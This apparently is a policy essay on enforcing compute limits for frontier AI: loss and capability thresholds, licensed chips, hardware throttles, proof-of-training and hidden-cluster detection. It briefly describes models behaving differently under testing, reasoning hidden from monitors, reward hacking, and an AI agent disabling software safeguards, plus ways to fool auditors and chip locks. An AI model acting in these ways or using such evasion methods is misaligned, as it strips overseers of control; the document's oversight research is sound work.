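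The better defence of compute limits is that the leading developers still want as much compute as they can get. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Some of that spending goes to serving customers. But even Kaplan, who plays down the size of individual training runs, regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

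A limit could also do some good without freezing capabilities. According to Ansari, the compute used for frontier training doubles about every six months, or grows fourfold a year. If efficiency also improved sixfold a year, a developer's effective compute would grow 24-fold a year, or 576-fold in two years. A developer held at the limit would get only the efficiency gains, or 36-fold growth in two years, which is smaller by a factor of 16. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that training runs may have grown more slowly lately, in which case the limit would make less difference. The limit would still be a crude backstop of the kind Aguirre has in mind, and it would slow the leading companies more than those far below it.

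Aguirre's cap may, however, limit the wrong thing. It applies to the compute behind one model or output, so a company could run thousands of small experiments to find better algorithms without any of them coming near the cap. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Tadepalli argues that extra research compute accounts for much of Anthropic's recent acceleration, and that this favours rules restricting research compute.

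*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes such a restriction. Companies would log what each of their chips was doing and cut the share of compute that goes to making models more capable. In the paper's example, the share falls from 66 per cent to 20. Tadepalli's equation implies that this would slow software progress by about 42 per cent if labour stayed the same. The effect could be larger because AI agents do some of the labour, and they also run on compute. Chip-hours are easy to add up, but it is harder to decide whether an experiment was for capability or for safety. Dean and Larsen think auditors could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat.

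### Measuring capability instead

If compute measures danger only indirectly, governments could instead base limits on what a model can do. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and that each company not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss sums up a broad range of ability in one number, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Unlike a compute limit, a loss limit also accounts for better algorithms automatically.

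Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He values loss as a research tool but thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most obvious is that it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives the figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests:

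| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Radar Digital points out that loss figures are also hard to compare between companies, because each company measures loss on its own text.

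Kaplan also objects that developers could easily make the loss look worse, for instance by changing how training winds down or by leaving the test text in a format the model isn't used to. Customers wouldn't complain, because they don't pay for low loss. To make a finished model score badly on capability tests, a developer would have to either sell a worse product or lie to the evaluators, and auditors are more likely to catch that lie than a manipulated loss.

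Kaplan also worries that a cap on loss would push companies to train smaller models with much more reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments, and a badly designed reward in even one of them can teach a model to misbehave to get a higher score. OpenAI fears that stronger pretraining lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, so monitors can't read it. Kaplan accepts that this happens but thinks unrestrained reinforcement learning is the greater risk.

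A limit on total FLOP is fairly hard to evade. An operation counts the same in pretraining and in reinforcement learning, so a developer can't get under the limit by moving work from one to the other. It would have to hide computation it had done, whereas it could get around a limit based on loss by inflating the loss.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add tests of the finished model and of its ability to evade monitoring. Kaplan would also measure how much AI speeds up AI research and how involved humans remain. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would test models before release. Companies might also wait some days before using a new model in their own capabilities research, to give evaluators time to examine it.

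Testing a model for dangerous capabilities comes closer to measuring what people fear than counting operations does, but most testing happens after the model exists. Aguirre thinks it is dangerous to build a system first and decide afterwards whether it is unsafe, because its owner will want to use it and thieves will want to steal it. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. A compute limit can stop a training run before anyone knows what it would have produced. Chips could in principle help enforce that limit, but they cannot measure whether the model being trained will be able to evade monitoring.

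The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, also regulates systems by their traits. The bill, which has not become law, would ban superintelligent AI and any system with a listed "precursor" trait, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A ban on traits doesn't weaken as algorithms improve, but its effectiveness depends on how well the traits are described. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, covered the bill in November with a headline saying it "Would Criminalize Today's AI". A developer can calculate in advance whether a run will exceed 10²⁷ FLOP, but may learn only from testing that a model has a forbidden trait, and by then the developer may already have broken the law.

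In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. AI does a growing share of the research at the leading companies, so a legislature would still have to decide how much human involvement a project needs to be legal. Kaplan's proposed measures of research speed and human involvement could help, though the companies hold most of the data.

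## Chips that stop without permission

A government that caps training compute needs a way to stop a developer who ignores the cap. Inspectors can shut down a data centre only if they know where it is. Offline licensing builds the enforcement into the chip, which works only while it holds a signed licence that runs out after a set amount of computation. Offline licensing is one of the two mechanisms in RAND's 2024 paper, and the security module that CNAS proposed would check for a similar licence.

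Castro (2024), in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, opposes chips that need a licence to run but gives a clear example of their purpose. Suppose Nvidia sells 10,000 chips to a company in India, which resells them to a Chinese firm. Nvidia or the US government can refuse to issue more licences, and the chips become useless when their current licences expire. Nobody has to find the chips or send them a shutdown signal, which an owner could block by unplugging a cable. Blocking a new licence would only make the chip stop.

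Following RAND, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides such a scheme into three parts. The licence sets how much work the chip may do. The meter measures how much it has done. The throttle stops or slows the chip once it has used up its allowance.

### One chip for one day

Chip makers could add a simple version by updating the firmware, the built-in software that operates a chip's hardware. Petrie (2024) explains how in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*. Suppose a regulator uses this design to license one H100 for one day. The chip runs at about 1.8 billion clock cycles a second, so the license would allow 1.56 × 10¹⁴ cycles.

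1. The owner sends the regulator the chip's device ID, a number that is unique to the chip and very hard to change. An email is enough, so the chip never has to go online.
2. The regulator writes a small file with the device ID, a licence number and the allowance, and signs it with a private key. Only someone with that key can make the signature, but the chip can check it using a matching public key in its firmware.
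3. The owner loads the file. The chip checks that the device ID is its own, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is a sensible number and that the signature is genuine.
4. If the file passes all four checks, the chip records the licence number and adds the allowance to its meter.
5. The chip then works normally, subtracting each clock cycle from the meter. After 24 hours the meter reaches zero, and the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it sends an error message and does no more computation.

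The signature stops an owner from forging licences, the device ID stops one licence from unlocking thousands of chips, and the licence number stops an owner from reusing a licence.

Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, or a little over six days at this speed. An owner can load several licences in advance to avoid interruptions, but can also hoard them. With a month of daily licences in reserve, a company could keep computing for a month after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that before issuing new licences, regulators ask for a signed statement from the chip, called an attestation, that it has used its old ones.

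Switching the chip off erases any remaining allowance. If the owner restarts the H100 three hours into a 24-hour allowance, the remaining 21 hours are lost. Saving them would require memory that the chip can rewrite but its owner can't.

The record of used licences also has to survive a restart, but if the chip kept it in ordinary flash memory, an owner could restore an old copy. Petrie prefers eFuses, tiny fuses that a chip can blow but not repair. Existing chips may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence used one fuse and a chip had 100 to last a five-year lifetime, each licence would have to cover about 18 days, and a regulator who wanted to halt computing in an emergency might have to wait that long.

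In Petrie's alternative, the chip creates a request containing random data each time it starts up, and the regulator signs that request. The chip then doesn't need a permanent record of old licences, but its owner has to contact the regulator after every restart.

### What the firmware lock needs

The lock works only if the owner can't replace the firmware. Many chips already check the manufacturer's signature on their firmware before they start, a feature called secure boot. The chips also need rollback protection, or an owner could reinstall an old, properly signed version from before licensing existed. A chip with this protection stores the lowest version number it will accept, and can raise that number but never lower it. The design's other main requirement is secure memory for the device ID and the record of used licences.

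Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 has all of these features, but they don't specify how much secure memory is free. In 2024 Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six, and that existing chips could have the lock within a year. Petrie thought the lock would probably be simpler than the restrictions on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021. Those restrictions had to distinguish mining from other work, which a licence check doesn't need to do.

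These are rough estimates for chips whose internal design is mostly secret. In 2026 Ansari still described on-chip metering and hardware off-switches as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. A firmware lock also does little against someone who can physically alter the chip, though Petrie expects such tampering to be hard to repeat across thousands of chips.

### What the meter can count

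Clock cycles are only one possible measure. O'Gara and colleagues list several others, and each misses something:

| What the chip counts | What it indicates | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Use of floating-point circuits | Precise multiplication | Work done with whole numbers |
| Use of integer circuits | Faster, less precise multiplication | Work done in floating point |
| Data moved to and from memory | Weights and training data in use | Repeated arithmetic on data already in the chip |
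| Data exchanged with other chips | Training or inference across many chips | Work that one chip does alone |
| Energy | How heavily the chip is working | The kind of work |
| Clock cycles | How long the chip has been running | Whether it did anything useful |

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track how long a chip is in use. A chip with several clocks could also compare them to detect tampering. The design only has to turn chips on and off, so it doesn't need a detailed record of their work.

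The drawback is that a cycle spent waiting for data uses up as much of the licence as one spent multiplying. At its top speed for 16-bit numbers, an H100 performs about 550,000 operations per cycle, so the daily licence allows up to 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A typical training run, at 40 per cent of that speed, would perform about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ and an idle chip almost none, but both would use up the licence.

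A meter that counted FLOP would fit the law more closely. The H100 already has counters for FLOP, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic between chips. According to Ansari, the RAND paper suggests adding logic to compare their readings with limits in a licence. Ansari considers this the cheapest way to meter a chip, but also the weakest against a hostile owner. Engineers designed the counters for debugging, and software can reach them through the firmware.

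The throttle can also take several forms, from restricting a single function, such as memory transfers, to stopping the chip altogether, as Petrie's does. In RAND's version, an unlicensed chip drops to 1 per cent of its normal performance. If the 2,400 smuggled chips in CNAS's account were H100s, together they would still do as much work as 24 licensed ones. That is more than the 16 that MIRI's draft treaty would allow outside a monitored facility, but the smuggled chips would need over three years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

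### Intel's version

Intel has already sold something similar, called Intel On Demand. It sold server processors with some functions switched off, including circuits that speed up encryption and compression, and charged customers to turn them on, either once for a permanent licence or according to use. Ansari reports that RAND compared its own scheme to this product.

Lenovo's *Enable Intel On Demand* describes how a customer unlocked a function. The customer placed an order, received a code by email, and entered it on Lenovo's website with the processor's ID. The site then generated an activation key to download and install. Error messages in Lenovo's *Troubleshooting & FAQs* show that a key would not work if it had the wrong processor ID or was already installed.

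The processor could also keep a meter, which by default counted the seconds each function had been active and the total time the processor had been on, according to Intel's documentation. The processor could sign a digital fingerprint of its licence and meter records so that another computer could check them.

Intel On Demand therefore had many of the parts a regulator would need, but it was easier to secure. The processor's main functions worked without a licence, so a customer who broke the lock would have gained only some extra features, whereas an AI developer who broke a compute lock might gain the use of an entire data centre.

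It also seems to have failed commercially. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that Intel archived the supporting software in November 2025 and removed most of the documentation from its website. Critics had complained that customers were paying twice for circuits already in the processor. Intel's newer "Granite Rapids" processors do not support the scheme, according to HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model*.

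Customer demand is therefore unlikely to lead chip makers to add compute licences. Governments could require the licences by law or offer chip makers something in return for adding them. Petrie suggests letting Nvidia sell locked chips to buyers that export controls would otherwise exclude.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

A firmware lock has a few weak points, and an attacker may need to defeat only one of them. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip. Each block controls a simple piece of logic that the chip needs in order to work. One block might contain a switch that reads the first digit of a data packet's address and sends the packet left for a 0 or right for a 1. If the chip doesn't have permission to run, the block stops the switch.

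Every block has its own usage allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. To get permission, the block generates a random 128-bit number, or nonce. The chip collects the nonces from its blocks, and the owner passes them to whoever authorises use. The authoriser signs a licence for each nonce, and each block checks the signature using a public key wired permanently into its circuits. If the signature is valid, the block adds to its allowance. It then subtracts one for every operation it permits, and permits no more when the allowance reaches zero.

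The nonce prevents an owner from reusing an old licence, and the block needs no permanent memory for this. Each new request contains a new number, so yesterday's signature won't match. If a million chips with 10,000 blocks each received licences twice a day for five years, the chance that a new nonce would match any previous one would be about one in 10²⁵.

The blocks are small. A compact signature-checking circuit takes about 9,000 logic gates, and Petrie estimates 40,000 transistors for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100.

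Disabling one block gains an attacker almost nothing, because the others still stop the parts of the chip they control, and a chip produces faulty results when only some of its circuits work. The attacker therefore has to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the logic inside them. Petrie writes in one place that an attacker must get past every block, and in another that they must get past the majority. Which applies presumably depends on whether the attacker can route work around a few disabled parts.

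Suppose each attempt to disable a block has a 99.9 per cent chance of succeeding without breaking anything. The chance of disabling all 10,000 blocks this way is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 22,000, and the attacker would have to start again on the next chip.

That calculation assumes that an attacker must defeat each block separately. If all 10,000 use the same signature method, a flaw in that method would let an attacker unlock every block at once. Petrie therefore recommends putting several block designs on the same chip. Some blocks could use a counter instead of random numbers, which would need about 2,000 one-time memory bits for five years of daily licences. Others could share a secret key with the authoriser.

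One design uses no cryptography. The manufacturer stores 10,000 secret bits in a block and gives the authoriser a copy. For each monthly licence, the block requests 50 of them, chosen at random. After about 100 licences, an eavesdropper would know at most half the secret and would typically have to guess 25 of the 50 bits. That would take around 2²⁵ attempts, or about a year if the block enforced a one-second delay between guesses.

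The blocks are small, but adding them takes more engineering work than their size suggests. Designers have to fit them into crowded circuits and check that no useful computation can avoid them, and a faulty block could disable a chip with a valid licence. The chip also has to send out its nonces, which may worry companies that keep their data centres cut off from the internet. Petrie estimates that the nonces total about 10 kilobytes, which is roughly right for a thousand blocks, but 10,000 nonces of 128 bits come to 160 kilobytes.

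### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

A full stop also interrupts harmless work on the same chip. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) and two colleagues at Princeton University describe controls that slow AI programs by varying amounts. RAND was concerned with smugglers, but the Princeton group worries that an AI agent with broad access to its own computer might disable any safeguard written in software, so they place the controls in circuits that software can't reach.

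The team simulated Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100, running the main calculations of language models. They treated two stages separately: reading a prompt, when the model processes many tokens at once, and writing a reply, when it produces one token at a time. They compared controls across the chip's memory system and chose four. Three act on the L2 cache, which holds data the chip would otherwise fetch from its slower main memory, and the fourth acts on smaller memories inside the chip's cores.

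The table shows how much performance drops when each control cuts its resource to an eighth or, for delay, makes the wait eight times as long. A flip-flop is a circuit that stores a single bit.

| Control | How it works | Loss when reading a prompt | Loss when writing a reply | Added flip-flops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache size | Blocks new data from part of the cache | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| Cache delay | Makes each request wait | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
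| Cache bandwidth | Limits how often the cache responds | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Core memory access | Limits how many sections can respond at once | 63% | 17% | 0 |

The additions are tiny. Even at two dozen transistors per flip-flop, the storage for the delay control would need about 260,000 transistors, roughly the number in six or seven of Petrie's security blocks. The designs are based on circuits already common in processors, which should make them easier to build and test.

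No single control slows both kinds of work by much more than half, so a regulator who wanted to slow a whole chatbot would have to combine several controls. Most combinations slow the chip less than the controls' separate effects would suggest, because once one part of the chip is the bottleneck, slowing another makes less difference. A few slow it more, such as shrinking the cache and slowing the main memory together. A smaller cache forces the chip to use its main memory more often, so this combination has an unusually large effect on reading.

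The controls are also fairly selective. The team tested them on six other programs, including graphics and scientific calculations, and most slowed much less than the language models did. But one scientific program slowed severely when the team restricted core memory, and switching off whole cores slowed nearly everything.

The controls that mainly affect reading take between a few thousand and 80,000 cycles to settle once activated. The A100 runs at 1.41 billion cycles a second, so 80,000 cycles last about 57 microseconds, not the 50 milliseconds given in the paper.

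A simulator is good at showing how a known program's running time changes when one part of a chip slows down. It also let the team compare many designs without manufacturing any. They checked how the programs used a real A100, but they never built the controls. As a result, they can't show whether the added circuits would fit a real layout or how they would affect its timing and power use. The team also assumed that nobody can alter the chip's circuits, so the study provides no evidence about resistance to physical attack.

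The tests also covered only inference. Training processes many tokens at once, so the results for reading are probably the better guide to it, but training also involves other calculations and constant communication between chips. The team didn't simulate newer chips but expects similar effects on them.

An 80 per cent loss is much milder than RAND's fallback. It makes a job take five times as long, so an owner with five times as many chips might finish on schedule. If an agent has started to misbehave, the delay could still give people time to investigate. Someone would first have to detect the problem and send the chip a trusted signal. Ma and Forzani leave detection to others and suggest that the chip check a cryptographic signature on any outside signal. In principle, a licence could use the same controls to set a chip's speed as well as its allowance.

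### Many chips, one model

The main gap in all these designs is that limiting each chip does not limit the total compute of many chips used together. In a typical training run, one H100 does 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP before its daily licence runs out. On its own, it would need about 79,000 years to reach Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. A company with 100,000 such chips could reach it in 289 days, using 28.9 million daily licences, without any chip exceeding its allowance.

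The same licences could cover ten separate models of 10²⁶ FLOP each, all of them legal, or 289 days of answering customers' questions with no training. Petrie's meters would show the same number of cycles in each case. Even a perfect FLOP counter wouldn't solve the problem, because it would measure how much computation a chip had done but not which model the computation was for.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose giving each chip a FLOP budget, so that training runs above a certain scale need new permission. This works only if the regulator also controls how many chips a developer combines. If every chip got 10²² FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of Aguirre's limit, a developer with 200,000 chips could train a model to 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the limit, without asking again. Running a model also uses up the budget, so a company that used its chips only to run a small translation model would eventually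 have to request more FLOP.

Limits on speed have the same problem. If the regulator throttles each H100 to half speed, a developer can still reach Aguirre's 10²⁰ FLOP/s with 200,000 of them instead of 100,000.

Counting licences, like counting chips, still gives a regulator an upper bound on computation. At their top speed for 16-bit numbers, 10,000 H100s can do at most 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. A regulator who issued only that many licences would know that the owner hadn't done enough computation on those chips that year to exceed Aguirre's limit, whatever they were running. But the owner could have added computation to an older model or rented other chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) treats a compute threshold as the amount above which a violation becomes possible, and proposes that inspectors verify all the compute beyond it. The largest developers have far more compute than that, so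 the bound does little to show whether they complied.

Licensing is better suited to a general halt. If the regulator stopped signing daily licences, every working lock would stop its chip within about a day, unless the chip's owner had hoarded licences. The regulator would not need to know which chips were training which model. The halt would also stop chips used by hospitals, laboratories and ordinary businesses, unless the regulator kept renewing their licences.

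Petrie suggests that security blocks might eventually permit only approved workloads or keep a signed log of the computations they allow, but leaves both to future work. For now, a regulator would have to learn which chips were used on a model and add up their counts without counting any work twice. Licences could give owners a reason to cooperate, because under CNAS's proposal, as Castro describes it, an owner who refused to report how it was using its chips could lose its renewals.

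## Proving how much computation a model used

Suppose a company tells a foreign government that it trained its latest model with 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, well under Aguirre's limit. Handing over the weights, data and code would let the government repeat the run, but it would also give away everything that makes the model valuable, and the repeat would take as much computation as the original. A practical proof has to take far less computation and reveal little beyond the total. It also has to account for the company's other chips, because an accurate record of one model's training doesn't rule out a second, secret model.

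### What a chip can sign for

Most proposals start with attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about its own state. According to Ansari, an H100 leaves the factory with secret keys fused into it. Once the chip has checked its firmware, it can sign a report of how it is set up. The report can include a hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. An outsider can check that a genuine chip signed the report and that the hash matches software they have approved.

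A trusted execution environment isolates a running program and its data from the rest of the machine, so that even the machine's owner can't read or change them. Combined with attestation, it could let a developer run an approved training program that counts its own operations and signs the total, while the weights stay private. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) names two companies that were working on such signed training records, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab. These records can show what software a developer ran, but they can't stop the developer from running something else.

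Nvidia's version, called confidential computing, now works across several chips, although Ansari wrote in April 2026 that it didn't yet. One mode protects all eight chips in an H100 or H200 server but leaves the links between them unencrypted. In B200 and B300 servers, Nvidia protects all eight chips and encrypts the links too. An earlier driver release supported only one B200 at a time, but a user in the Nvidia forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* confirmed that eight worked with a later one. VentureBeat reported that the newer Vera Rubin rack, whose chips are in full production, encrypts the links among its 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors.

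A training run on 100,000 chips would fill about 1,400 of those racks. Nvidia has also been working on this. The programme of the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) lists a talk on Nvidia's multi-node system and the difficulty of attesting dozens of devices as one. A regulator would still need a way to combine the reports into a total amount of computation for each model.

### Snapshots, transcripts and inspections

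Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a scheme that relies on inspectors as well as on the chips' own reports. During training, developers split a large model's weights among many chips, so each chip holds a piece of the model. The scheme uses those pieces as evidence:

1. At random moments, the firmware pauses a chip, copies its piece of the weights and computes a hash. The developer stores the copy, and the chip keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to. Because the timing is random, the developer can't swap in fake weights just beforehand.
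2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the settings, the data in order, and full copies of the weights at intervals, called checkpoints. It gives the inspectors hashes of the transcript, so it can't change the transcript later.
3. The inspectors pick chips at random from a directory of who owns each one. They check the serial numbers, look for tampering and read the stored hashes.
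4. For each stored hash, the developer has to produce the transcript of the run behind it. It does this on a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster repeats the training between a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and compares the results. They need only match approximately, because hardware noise makes two identical runs drift apart.
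5. If the transcript passes, a program on the same cluster checks whether the run broke the rules. The inspectors see the answer but not the transcript.

A large run leaves snapshots on many chips, so inspectors need to check only a sample. Suppose they want a 90 per cent chance of catching any run of 10²⁷ FLOP among the world's 20.2 million AI chips, and assume the chips are all H100s. The inspectors look for snapshots from the second half of the run, because a developer might have stopped soon after an early one. If that half took a year at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip, it would occupy about 15,900 chips. If chips save a snapshot every ten days on average, 95 per cent of them will have one from the past month.

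The chance q that a randomly chosen chip holds such a snapshot is therefore about 0.075 per cent. The chance that n inspections all fail to find one is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 10 per cent after about 3,100 inspections in a year. Shavit expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year, so three or four inspectors would be enough. Checking compliance with MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would take a thousand times as many inspections and about 3,100 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

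The weak point is the test of whether a training transcript is genuine. Shavit leaves a provably secure and efficient test as an open problem, and researchers have already fooled earlier methods. Those methods were meant to catch someone falsely claiming another developer's model. Here the cheater is the developer that trained the model, which knows how the real run went and may be willing to use more computation on a forgery than on the run itself.

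One defence Shavit suggests is for developers to commit to their settings and data before training, when they can't yet know what weights the chips will record. Another is to require every run to start from random weights that anyone can regenerate from a short seed. Otherwise a developer could present one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last stopped. Committing to the data in advance is hard with reinforcement learning, because the model's own behaviour produces much of the data.

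### Cheaper proofs and complete accounts

Some researchers would replace the trusted cluster with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that training is much harder to prove than inference because it is far longer and each step depends on the one before. One method takes just under a second to prove each update to a model with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, proving a single update to a trillion-weight model would take about a day, and a training run can have millions of updates. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduces the work by proving only changes to a limited set of weights, but this leaves out the original training, which usually takes most of the computation.

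*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) uses spot checks instead. After each update, the system condenses the weights into a much smaller set of numbers, hashes them, and adds the hash to a chain where each entry depends on the previous one. It also repeats randomly chosen updates. A developer who secretly alters the weights must either change the condensed numbers or alter a great many weights at once, which makes cheating easier to catch.

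Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with between 100 million and 2 billion weights. For the largest, it added at most 19 per cent to training time and 11 per cent to memory use. That makes it far more practical than a zero-knowledge proof, though frontier models are much larger than those tested. They wanted to help researchers trust one another's results, but a regulator could use the same record to add up the computation in each update. The fast version depends on a small, deliberately obscured program that they assume the developer can't forge or modify. A government trying to hide a training run would put much more effort into breaking that program than most academics would.

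None of these proofs shows that a developer didn't train another model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a way to check this, called "compute accounting". A data centre keeps a register of everything its chips did, and verifiers rerun some of the jobs. The operator has to show that the chip-hours still unaccounted for are too few for a forbidden run.

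Suppose a company with 100,000 H100s can account for 97 per cent of their time over a year. At top speed, the chips could have performed about 9.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the missing 3 per cent. That is less than a tenth of Aguirre's limit, so the company couldn't have trained a model over that limit from scratch in the gap. But it could have completed more than 90 training runs at MIRI's limit.

### A guarantee processor for each chip

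Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would automate much of this. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) develops an idea by David "davidad" Dalrymple, a co-author. A small guarantee processor sits beside the AI chip, and a secure enclosure surrounds both. If someone breaks in, the enclosure erases the secret key the device uses to sign its reports, and may also destroy the chip.

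In the most robust design, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor. The processor encrypts outgoing data so that only approved devices can read it, which means it can identify which chips are working together. It can also repeat a small random part of the AI chip's calculations to check them. Petrie and Aarne suggest building the processor into the network card, which already handles traffic between servers and is easier to replace than the AI chip.

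The guarantee processors can then follow a model's computation from chip to chip. Each one keeps a log with a separate entry for every chip that has contributed, and attaches the log to any data it sends. The receiving processor adds any new entries. Where both logs have an entry for the same chip, it keeps the larger number. With two chips and arbitrary units of work, it goes like this:

| What happens | Chip A's log | Chip B's log |
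|---|---|---|
| A does 2 units and sends the result to B | A: 2 | A: 2 |
| B does 1 unit and sends its result to A | A: 2, B: 1 | A: 2, B: 1 |
| A does 4 more units and sends the result to B | A: 6, B: 1 | A: 6, B: 1 |

The correct total is 7. If each chip had kept a single running total and added each total that arrived with the data, B would have ended up with 12, because it would have counted the same work more than once. A log for a million sources takes only about 30 megabytes.

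This comes close to counting the computation in Aguirre's compute causal graph, but the total can be too high or too low. A chip's entry includes all its work since it was last switched on, even work for another customer. A chip that generates only rejected training samples sends nothing, so its work doesn't appear in the log, although the European Commission would count those samples.

A developer could also save a half-trained model, restart the chips and load the model as if it were ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne propose that the devices record a hash of all outside data and require either an auditor's approval or a delay. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per run and a three-month delay, a developer who kept restarting would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. The devices would still have difficulty detecting several separately trained models that work as one system, with each question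 going to whichever model handles it best.

### Verifying or enforcing

A flexHEG that only verifies would let a run continue past 10²⁷ FLOP. The developer could not then get a signed certificate that the model was under the limit, and governments would have to decide what to do. A flexHEG that enforces the limit would block the operation that would take the model past it.

Enforcement needs stronger hardware than verification, because an enforcing device has to disable the chip before its owner can get round the rule, whereas verification only requires that inspectors can see signs of tampering afterwards. An enforcing device also has to stop, or fall back to a basic set of permitted uses, if the owner refuses to install new rules. A device that only verifies can leave updates to the owner, because each certificate records which rules the device used. In both versions, the guarantee processor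 could require signatures from, say, five out of seven named governments before accepting new rules. As a middle course, owners could bind their own chips to a rule for a fixed period.

Dalrymple's original idea was for the chips to enforce every rule themselves, without reporting to anyone. Petrie and colleagues doubt that early versions could do this. A chip can't determine whether its owner is looking for a software flaw to repair it or to exploit it, and nobody can define "safe" precisely enough for a chip to check. A FLOP limit is one of the easier rules to enforce, because checking it is mostly arithmetic.

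### How much of this exists

In April 2025, a flexHEG prototype could measure a chip's power use, but no complete system existed. Petrie and Aarne outlined a programme costing $10 million to $100 million to build the enclosure, the guarantee processor, a reliable log of computations and automatic checks. They thought deployment could take two to four years if the parts were easy to add to existing hardware. If chip makers had to build them into new chips, those chips might take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace the others in frontier development.

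Ansari reviewed 20 hardware-level mechanisms for governing AI and rated how close each was to use. Some appear more than once in the ratings because a simple version is ready but a secure one isn't:

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, physical inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | Customer identity checks, chip registries, attestation using commercial chips |
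| Needs research and development | FLOP meters on chips, proof of training, flexHEGs, off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that need cryptographic approval from several parties, limits on networking built into chips |

The mechanisms that treaties most need, including FLOP meters, proof of training and hardware enforcement, are among the least mature. A national regulator can often rely on simpler evidence, such as billing records, because it has legal power over the companies. Software can distinguish AI training from other work with 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative data centres, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work, as governments under a treaty may do.

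These ratings are judgements based on published work, and Ansari chose the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Nvidia's progress removes one of the two main reasons for the low rating of trusted execution environments, but not the other, which is that their designers generally don't try to stop sophisticated physical attacks. According to Ansari, CNAS expected secure versions to take another four years to become widespread enough after chip makers had developed them.

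### A cluster that attests to nothing

A government could let inspectors into all its declared data centres, where every record is genuine, and train an illegal model somewhere else. The signatures on those records would not reveal the illegal training.

Shavit's chip directory helps if the hidden chips are listed in it. If a company has secretly moved 10,000 of its 200,000 registered chips, 45 random requests have a 90 per cent chance of including at least one chip it can't produce. But inspectors can't ask for chips they don't know about. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to an owner. Much of the remainder is probably traceable too, according to the paper, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. That is an upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster, since those chips may be scattered among many owners.

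The other option is to look for the building. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. In one study, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. The table shows how long a hidden site would need, at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s per chip:

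| Hidden H100s | How easy the site is to find | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Difficult to conceal | 289 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | Mostly detectable unless someone conceals it | 8 years | 3 days |
| 1,000 | Cooling resembles a hospital's or supermarket's | 79 years | 29 days |
| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container | 790 years | 289 days |

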